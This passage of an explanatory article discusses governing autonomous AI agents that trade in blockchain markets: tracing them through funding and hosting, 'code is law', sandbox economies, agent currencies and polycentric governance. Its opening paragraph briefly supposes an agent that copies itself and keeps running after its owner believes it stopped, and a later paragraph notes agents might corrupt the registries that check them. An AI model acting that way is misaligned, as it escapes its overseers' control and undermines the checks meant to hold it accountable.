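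Investigators can look for whoever first funded an agent's wallet, pays for its servers or cashes out its profits. Hosting companies and some token issuers can also cut the agent off, even if they are not to blame for what it did. Reid and colleagues also consider an agent that copies itself and keeps running after its owner believes it has stopped. Its actions could still be traced to the organisation that first deployed it, although nobody there would be supervising it.

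### Who should set the rules

Supporters of "code is law" hold that any move the software allows is permitted. The main appeal is certainty, because everyone can inspect the rules in advance and no official can reinterpret them later. Eisenberg defended his trades this way, as a legal strategy that exploited a flaw in the platform's design.

However, few users can read a smart contract well enough to find its flaws. Blockchain communities have also sometimes rejected the software's result. In 2016, most of Ethereum's users agreed to undo the DAO theft. More recently, the blockchain Gnosis Chain changed its software to recover $9 million lost in a hack of the exchange Balancer, DL News reports.

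Prosecutors and many regulators would apply existing law to blockchain traders, on the view that a lie or a rigged price does the same damage whether a person or a program processes the trade. Victims would not have to wait for new laws. But judges must decide what promise a button or a validator's signature conveyed after people have already acted on it, and a trader may learn only in court that a tactic was illegal.

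Other researchers want to design the market before agents fill it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. It classifies such economies by whether people planned them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect an unplanned economy with few barriers between it and the human one unless people intervene. They worry that a crash among fast-trading agents could then spread to everyone else.

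One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with controls on converting it into ordinary money. Suppose two people's agents are trying to book the same holiday apartment. One could give way in return for some of this currency, then spend it on something its owner wants more. Auctions and shared goals, such as a scientific project, could also steer what agents do.

These design ideas are untested. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless and that no single party controls how open the economy is. An agent that can already earn dollars would have little reason to accept a restricted currency unless most of its trading partners did too.

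Reid and colleagues examine a more gradual approach called polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate side by side. An agent could get its identity from one body and check a stranger's record with another. It would deal mainly with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. This approach needs no world authority, but the standards do not bind anyone who stays out, and agents may corrupt the registries meant to check them. An organisation that considers this too risky can instead give its agent a narrow task and few powers.

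### Whether each remedy brings back a central party

One objection is that every substitute gives power back to somebody. An identity issuer can turn people away. Whoever filters a reputation system decides which reviews are fake, and escrow needs a judge whenever the software cannot check what the seller delivered. Several companies now backing x402 already run large payment networks.

These powers are arguably narrower than an exchange's. An escrow judge can decide one sale wrongly but cannot ban the seller from every market. Some remedies need no judge, such as a spending cap that a wallet enforces or a calculation that a contract can check. A limited enforcer may also be worth having. Flashbots could ban miners who stole searchers' trades, and its private channel might not have worked without that threat.

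Another reply is that users can choose among several providers. If ten companies issue identities and sellers accept any of them, no single company can shut a trader out. But users may have little choice in practice, as on Ethereum, where anyone can build blocks but three builders dominate.

Having many issuers also makes it easier for a cheat to find a careless one. Sellers would then need a list of issuers to trust, and whoever kept a widely used list would have much of the power the arrangement was meant to avoid. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites, as the closest model for agent identity. They suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but as of August 2026 none had taken on the job.
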